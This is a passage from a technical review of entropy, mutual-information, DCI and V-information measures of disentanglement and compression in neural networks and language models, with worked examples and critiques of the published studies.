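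The medium model's training on CFQ had two phases. In the first 1,000 steps, training accuracy peaked, and regularity and disentanglement rose for tokens and parts of speech. Over thousands of further steps, information slowly fell, bigram regularity rose, and token regularity fell. Accuracy on the difficult test set began to improve only about 10,000 steps after training accuracy peaked. Conklin and Smith interpret the second phase as the representations becoming robust to noisy weight updates, but they did not test this by perturbing the weights.

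Among 100 runs of the medium model on SLOG, those with higher disentanglement tended to have lower training loss during the first phase. The rank correlations reached −0.71 for parts of speech and −0.58 for tokens, but disappeared after about 600 steps, as the loss approached its minimum.

The evidence on generalisation is weaker. Among ten runs of the medium model on CFQ, those with higher bigram disentanglement tended to do better on the difficult test set (r = 0.65, p = 0.04), and bigram regularity showed a similar relationship (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). Conklin and Smith had several measures and three kinds of label to choose from, so one p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The runs also differed very little in accuracy. The mean was 7.6%, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points.

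Higher token disentanglement did not indicate a better model either. The larger models had lower token disentanglement than the smaller ones, but higher bigram disentanglement and better test accuracy. They also compressed each unit more. Conklin and Smith compare this with Morse code, which uses fewer symbols than the alphabet but needs longer messages.

### Clusters, single units and rare labels

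Conklin and Smith acknowledge the finding by Goldfeld and colleagues that binned entropy measures clustering. They reply that they want to measure clustering, to learn whether vectors with the same label lie close together or spread out. This is a good defence of the scores as descriptions of geometry, but it does not justify reading them as the amount of information a layer contains, because later layers may still separate two tokens that share a bin.

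Averaging over units also misses information that the units carry only in combination. Suppose a layer has two units, and the token "bank" gives the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), while "shop" gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each unit takes the values 0 and 1 equally often for both tokens, so disentanglement is 0, although the two units together identify the token. If we replace the units with their sum and difference, "bank" gives (0, 0) and (2, 0), while "shop" gives (1, −1) and (1, 1). With three bins per unit, the tokens no longer share a bin in either unit, and disentanglement is 1.

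Conklin and Smith's estimator is invariant only to shifting or rescaling single units. They describe it as invariant to linear transformations, but the one in this example takes the score from its minimum to its maximum. Rescaling a ReLU unit no longer looks like compression, whereas it did with fixed-width bins.

The measure also uses "disentanglement" in a different sense from the metrics for variational autoencoders. It measures whether the labels occupy separate regions, while those metrics measure whether separate units represent separate factors. Suppose A and B are independent binary labels. If one unit outputs A and the other outputs B, each label has a divergence of 1 in its own unit and 0 in the other, so the score, which is the average, is 0.5. If both units output A + 2B, each label has a divergence of 1 in both units, and the score is 1. The mutual information gap would reverse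 this ranking, giving the first network 1 and the second 0.

The choice of labels also affects the measured disentanglement, especially when some labels are rare. Suppose a unit has ten bins, and the network places tokens in them at random. A token that occurs only once falls in one bin, while the other tokens together are spread evenly across all ten. The divergence is then about 0.76, although the network has learned nothing about the token. Bigrams are rarer than tokens, and tokens are rarer than parts of speech, so rarity may explain some of the increase in disentanglement from part of speech to bigram. It cannot explain changes during training, because the dataset stays the same.

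Rare labels also count as much as common ones in the averages, so regularity is not a true mutual information and can be negative. Suppose there are four bins, and one token makes up 90% of a text and always falls into the same bin, while the only other token is spread evenly over all four. The true mutual information is 0.30 bits, but regularity is 0.50 − (0 + 2)/2 = −0.50 bits.

### Soft entropy

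Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis, extended the measures to large language models. Binning whole vectors with thousands of units requires too much memory, and binning each unit separately misses joint structure. Conklin therefore introduced an estimator called soft entropy:

1. Rescale every vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. Draw a set of random directions, called anchors.
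3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between each vector and each anchor, and multiply it by a constant.
4. Convert each vector's results into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, so that the closest anchors get the largest shares.
5. Average the shares over all vectors, and calculate the entropy of this average.

The anchors replace the bins, but each vector is divided among several anchors, which we can think of as noise in the measurement. Suppose there are two anchors in opposite directions, and a token's vector always points exactly at one of them, so the cosines are 1 and −1. If the constant is 1, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and the token has a conditional entropy of 0.53 bits although its vector never changes. With the constant of 100 that Conklin used, the conditional entropy is practically zero. The constant therefore plays a similar role to the noise level s in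 the earlier examples.

Conklin also redefined disentanglement as

[H(Z) − Σ p(label) H(Z|label)] / H(label),

where p(label) is the label's frequency. This is the mutual information between the label and the anchor shares, as a fraction of the label's entropy. Common tokens now count more than rare ones, and the measure can detect tokens that overlap in every unit but point in different directions.

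Conklin tested the estimator on Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose entropy has an exact formula. It was more accurate than full binning but slightly less accurate than clustering in the higher dimensions. Hidden states in a language model are unlikely to be Gaussian, so the test gives only limited support for using the estimator on them.

The thesis found broadly similar training phases in BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token. Both first separated tokens and then represented more context. Overall entropy fell late in training in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but not in BERT.

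Conklin then compared 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. Versions in which context accounted for a larger share of the entropy later did better on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question (r = 0.41). Those in which token identity accounted for a larger share did better on SST-2, which asks whether a review is positive or negative (r = 0.25). Disentanglement predicted performance poorly, and its only significant correlation was between context disentanglement and SST-2 performance (r = −0.20).

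The published p-values for the two positive correlations are below 0.001 and 0.005. They were calculated as if the 125 fine-tuned models were independent, but these models came from only 25 pretrained versions. With 25 independent points, correlations of the same size would have p-values of about 0.04 and 0.23.

### Compression in 47 language models

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied soft entropy to the information bottleneck theory. They used 100 anchors and set the constant to about √(2d ln 100), where d is the number of units. This is about 217 for OLMo2 32B, which has 5,120 units and is the largest model whose training they followed. Cosines between random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so vectors with more units need a larger constant to keep the shares equally concentrated.

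They used the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, as the input label X, and the same number of tokens after it as the output label Y. They could not condition on the full text before each token because many of these contexts occur only once. The data were 10,000 samples of web text. They call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, and define optimality as the ratio of expressivity to complexity. A ratio of 1 means that the representation contains as much information about the output as about the input.

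During OLMo2 7B's training, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Complexity then fell while expressivity stayed high, as the theory predicts. The 32B model behaved similarly, but the 1B model did not approach a ratio of 1. Halving the number of anchors or using other datasets changed the values for the 7B model but not the overall pattern.

The exact mutual information between prompt and state almost certainly stays constant, so the falling estimate does not mean the model has lost information about its input. The estimate can fall because vectors for different tokens point in more similar directions, or because context spreads out the vectors for each token.

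Conklin and colleagues then compared these measures with the average scores of 47 trained models, from six families, on six benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. The table shows the rank correlations. The first three measures use single tokens as labels.

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
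| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the mutual information between the representation and a label for whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. It was the strongest predictor, although it does not measure compression. Optimality did not predict performance on the instruction-following benchmark (r = 0.07). Models in the same family share much of their data and training methods, so there are fewer than 47 independent cases.

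The ratio is also less reliable for longer contexts. If every four-token sequence occurs only once, each conditional entropy is that of a single vector's anchor shares. The average is then the same for X and Y, so complexity equals expressivity and the ratio is exactly 1, whatever the network has learned. Conklin and colleagues found that models came closer to a ratio of 1 with longer contexts and attributed this to the pressure to represent tokens in context, but some of the effect may come from rare sequences. They warn that the four-token estimates are noisy, and this problem affects the single-token correlations in the table much less.

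### The entropy of a similarity matrix

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used an entropy that requires neither bins nor labels. They write the vectors as the rows of a matrix Z and calculate K = ZZᵀ, which contains the similarity (dot product) of every pair of vectors. The eigenvalues of K show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each principal direction. Dividing them by their sum gives proportions p_i, and the entropy is

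S = −Σ p_i log2 p_i.

For two vectors of length 1, S is 1 bit if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are identical. If the cosine between them is 0.9, the proportions are 0.95 and 0.05, and S is 0.29 bits. The ordinary entropy of two different, equally likely vectors is 1 bit however close together they are, so S can differ between deterministic networks that have the same ordinary entropy. But rotating all the vectors together does not change K, so S cannot show whether separate units represent separate factors.

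Skean and colleagues calculated this entropy for the tokens within a prompt. It dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stayed high throughout BERT. They also tested each layer's representations on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and in nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the final one. In Pythia, layers with lower entropy tended to perform better, so higher entropy is not necessarily better.

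They connect the measure to information theory through the inequality I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z), and suggest interpreting H(Z) as S, the entropy of the similarity matrix. The inequality can fail under this interpretation. For two equally likely prompts whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the mutual information is 1 bit but S is 0.29 bits.

The entropy drop in the middle layers may also have a simpler cause than the information filtering Skean and colleagues proposed. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces most of it to extremely large activations on the token that marks the beginning of the text. If a prompt has 100 token vectors, all perpendicular to each other and of length 1, the entropy is 6.64 bits. If one vector grows to length 100, the entropy falls to 0.14 bits, even though the other 99 are unchanged. Soft entropy avoids this problem because it rescales every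 vector to length 1.

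## Trained predictors and usable information

Another way to use labels is to train a predictor on a network's activations and measure how well it recovers each factor. Any predictor we can train is limited, like the decoders that rebuilt images from activations, so it can recover factors better from one network than from another that holds the same Shannon information.

### Entropy over importance weights

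Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a widely used metric of this kind. It is known as DCI, after its three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The disentanglement score takes four steps:

1. Record the units for many labelled inputs.
2. For each factor v_j, train a regressor to predict v_j from all the units.
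3. Read off the importance R_ij of unit z_i for predicting v_j. In a linear regressor, this is the absolute value of the unit's weight.
4. Divide each unit's importances by their sum, which gives proportions P_ij, and calculate their entropy.

With K factors, the score of one unit is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

A unit's score is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score averages the unit scores, weighted by each unit's total importance, so dead units hardly count. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importances across the units. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error.

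The entropy in D_i describes how a unit's importance spreads over the K factors. It does not measure uncertainty about Z, so it does not become zero or infinite when the encoder has no noise. On the 1,024 heart images, exact linear regression gives these scores:

| What the two units output | Disentanglement | WSEPIN, bits |
|---|---|---|
| a; b | 1 | 5 |
| a + 0.01b; b + 0.01a | 0.92 | 0 |
| a + 1.414b; b + 1.414a | 0.02 | 0 |

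In the second row, the regressor for a gives the first unit about 100 times the weight of the second. In the third row, it gives them similar weights. The rotated units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which MISJED and distance correlation score as perfectly separate, get a disentanglement score of 0. If the second unit is constant and the network has lost b, disentanglement is still 1, but the prediction error for b shows the loss.

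Eastwood and Williams tested the metric on synthetic images of a teapot with five factors: two angles and three colour values. They used a linear regressor (lasso) and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The errors below are scaled so that always guessing the average would score 1. PCA is a standard linear method for compressing data, and InfoGAN is an image generator trained so that its code can be recovered from its images.

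| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN had the lowest error with the linear regressor, and the VAE had the lowest with the forest. The VAE's error for the teapot's elevation fell from 0.60 with the linear regressor to 0.09 with the forest, so its units encoded elevation in a form that a linear regressor could barely use.

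### Predictive V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the choice of predictor part of the definition of information. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f takes a representation z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to every value y of the factor Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

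H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log2 f[z](y)].

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without access to Z, and the V-information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

The family V must allow predictors to ignore Z, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

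Suppose one layer has two units that hold independent random bits a and b. The next layer has a single unit that outputs a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. All values in the table are in bits.

| Quantity | First layer: a, b | Second layer: a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon information about the input | 2 | 1 |
| Shannon information about a XOR b | 1 | 1 |
| Linear V-information about a XOR b | 0 | 1 |

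At the first layer, a linear predictor computes a weighted sum of a and b and converts it to a probability. Neither bit alone changes the 50% chance that the answer is 1. Any weights that improve the prediction for some of the four inputs worsen it at least as much for the others, so the best linear predictor always predicts 50%. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without access to the layer. At the second layer, a large enough weight on the single unit brings the loss as close to zero as we like.

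Shannon information about a factor cannot rise in this way, because the data processing inequality says that a function of Z never has more mutual information with Y than Z itself. An unlimited predictor gains nothing from such a function because it could apply the function on its own. A linear predictor cannot compute XOR, so it can benefit from a layer that does. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same Shannon information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

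If a transformer keeps every prompt distinct, every layer has the same Shannon information about any label of the prompt, but V-information can differ between layers and change during training. V-information from a whole layer still doesn't measure disentanglement, because linear predictors can undo a rotation. The clean units a and b together have the same linear V-information about each factor as their rotated versions.

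### InfoMEC

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by using two kinds of information in its InfoMEC metrics. Modularity and compactness use ordinary mutual information between a single unit and a factor, divided by the factor's entropy. Explicitness uses the V-information that all units together provide about each factor, with linear predictors.

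For modularity, Hsu and colleagues divide each unit's largest normalised mutual information by the sum of that unit's values over all factors. If a unit has values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three factors, this ratio is 0.8. The lowest possible ratio with three factors is 1/3, so they rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.70. The final score is the average over units. Compactness makes the same calculation for each factor across the units. Modularity and compactness cannot both be perfect if there are more active units than factors. Hsu and colleagues consider modularity more important, as does *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024).

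#### Nearest neighbours instead of bins

Estimates of mutual information with a deterministic unit again depend on resolution. Hsu and colleagues showed that scores change drastically with the number of bins, so they used a nearest-neighbour estimator for continuous units. For a discrete factor, the estimator finds the third-nearest image to each image among those with the same factor value, measuring distance by the difference in the unit's output. It then counts all the images within that distance. If the count is barely more than three, the unit's value identifies the factor well.

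For the unit a + 0.01b on the heart images, this gives about 5 bits for a and none for b, while the exact value is 5 bits for each. Images with the same vertical position b are about 1 apart in the unit's output, with dozens of images at other vertical positions between them. Rescaling the unit does not change the counts.

The estimator can still detect a tiny trace if the sample is dense enough. Suppose each heart also comes in 32 shades, numbered c, and the unit outputs a + 0.01b + 0.0001c. Images with the same two positions now form tight groups, so the estimate for b rises to about 5 bits. Hsu and colleagues found that using more or fewer neighbours hardly changed their scores, but the estimate still depends on how many images there are and how the unit's values cluster.

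They also trained autoencoders whose units can each take only ten learned values. For these, they could calculate mutual information by counting, without an estimator. Such values work like bins, but they are part of the model, because the decoder receives only the rounded output. These are the scores on Shapes3D, a set of simple synthetic scenes:

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
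|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Autoencoder with ten values per unit | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Linear predictors could recover the factors almost perfectly from either deterministic autoencoder, but the plain autoencoder mixed several factors in each unit. The metrics therefore give different and plausible scores to networks without encoder noise. Across the models and datasets in the study, modularity had a rank correlation of 0.80 with DCI's disentanglement score.

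### Factors spread over several units

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) points out that comparing each factor with one unit at a time misses information that units hold only in combination. Suppose a layer has three units that output a, b and a XOR b, and the factor is a XOR b. The third unit has 1 bit of information about the factor, and each of the others has none on its own. The mutual information gap is therefore 1, the maximum, even though the first two units together also determine the factor.

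They also objected that metrics can match the same unit to several factors. Their own two tests first match each factor to a different unit, choosing the assignment with the highest total mutual information:

- Single-neuron classification divides the matched unit into as many bins as the factor has values and measures how accurately the bin identifies the value, adjusted for chance.
- Neuron knockout trains a small neural network to predict the factor from all units, trains another without the matched unit, and measures the drop in accuracy.

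In the XOR example, knocking out the third unit doesn't reduce accuracy, because a small neural network can compute a XOR b from the other two. With linear predictors, accuracy would fall from 100% to chance and the layer would look perfectly disentangled.

Such redundancy was common in trained models. For a β-VAE on Shapes3D, a small network using all units predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy on average, a linear predictor reached 79.0%, and single-neuron classification reached 19.9%. Removing the matched unit lowered accuracy by just 8 percentage points.

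#### Recognising new combinations

Mahon and colleagues then tested whether the metrics predict compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar features. They removed all images with a particular shape and size, trained a model and a classifier on the rest, and tested the classifier on the missing combination. The best model identified both features correctly in 30% of cases after adjusting for chance, compared with 89% when they split the images at random. The table shows how strongly some of the metrics correlated with accuracy on new combinations.

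| Metric | All three datasets | Shapes3D only |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.571 | 0.800 |
| DCI, combined | 0.493 | 0.717 |
| DCI, completeness | 0.414 | 0.819 |

Single-neuron classification was the best predictor in both columns. Neuron knockout came second over all datasets, but on Shapes3D it did worse than several older metrics.

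These correlations come from six models on three datasets, so the first column has 18 points and the second has six. Accuracy was close to zero for every model on the other two datasets, so most of the evidence comes from the six Shapes3D points. One model, a VAE trained with some labels, had both the highest single-neuron score and the highest accuracy. Without it, the Shapes3D correlation for single-neuron classification falls to about 0.43, compared with about 0.66 for the mutual information gap. The study shows that pairwise metrics miss real redundancy, but it is weak evidence that the new tests predict generalisation better.

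### The choice of predictor

All these scores depend on which predictor we train and how well we train it. With an unlimited predictor, the score is again the same for every network that keeps its inputs distinct. A predictor that is too weak misses factors that the network may use. Hsu and colleagues found that DCI's scores changed greatly with the maximum depth of the decision trees, and that a poorly chosen depth can easily lead to overestimates of disentanglement and completeness.

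In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) found large effects of this kind in ordinary image networks. They predicted hue, saturation and brightness with either a single-layer probe or one with hidden layers. For a supervised vision transformer, the two probes' errors differed by 13 points for hue, 20 for saturation and 36 for brightness, so how much information about brightness the network appears to contain depends on the probe.

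They measured disentanglement by changing one property of an image, such as its brightness, and checking how much worse a probe predicted another, such as its hue. This works on any deterministic network and requires no entropy estimate. DINO, which learns from unlabelled images, did well, while the supervised vision transformer did poorly. Some of the added error may arise because the altered images differ from those the probes were trained on.

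In response to the general objection, Xu and colleagues say that V-information states its assumptions openly, "as a feature instead of a bug". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as an "observer-relative" version of Shannon information. The predictor family specifies whose ability to extract information we are measuring. Linear predictors are suitable for measuring what a unit in the next layer could extract from the current layer, since such a unit starts by computing a weighted sum. To find out whether anyone could recover a user's age from stored activations, we would need the strongest predictors available.

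This answers the objection to choosing a family, but training remains a problem because V-information is defined by the best predictor in the family. For linear predictors, training can reliably find the best fit to the data, and Xu and colleagues proved that with bounded data the estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. For neural networks, training may stop at a worse predictor, so a low score could reflect poor training instead of a lack of usable information.

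We can also test several predictor families instead of relying on one. DCI-ES, an extension of DCI, adds an explicitness score based on how quickly the prediction loss falls as predictors become more powerful. A network gets a high score if its factors are easy to read with weak predictors.

### Probes on language models

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measured V-information layer by layer in language models, to see where information from the prompt becomes usable for the answer. Most studies of language models report a probe's raw accuracy or R² instead. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that such scores mean little without two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The useful result is the share of the gap that the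 probe recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg recalculated the results of four published studies with floors based on the input alone, such as counts of short letter sequences in a place name. One study trained probes on Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. Garg also assessed a later version of this probe, which predicted whether a disc belonged to the player to move (mine) or the opponent (theirs) rather than predicting its colour. The Othello floor used only which player had placed each disc, without simulating flips. The first row shows R² and the others show accuracy.

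| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Attributes of a chatbot's user, such as age | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

For places worldwide, the floor was already 0.61, but the probes recovered roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The high scores for user attributes are almost no evidence about the model, because the conversations were written to reveal those attributes and a simple text classifier did about as well. Garg could not estimate the ceilings outside Othello and set them to 1, so the shares recovered in those cases are approximate.

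The two Othello rows are a real counterpart of the XOR example. A disc is black if either it belongs to the opponent or the player to move is black, but not both. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between disc color and disc owner, so the two descriptions are equivalent in Shannon's terms. But a linear probe can accurately read only disc owner.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied DCI-ES to sparse autoencoders trained on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high, but completeness was low. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy.

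They then amplified the feature that correlated best with each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure the effects. If the high disentanglement scores carried over to the model's behaviour, amplifying a feature should have changed only the intended concept. For one standard type of sparse autoencoder on Pythia, the intended change was on average only 0.29 times as large as all the unintended changes combined. The effects of amplifying two features together were almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features did not explain the unintended changes. However, they amplified each feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, which may have caused some of the unintended changes by pushing the model far outside its normal range.
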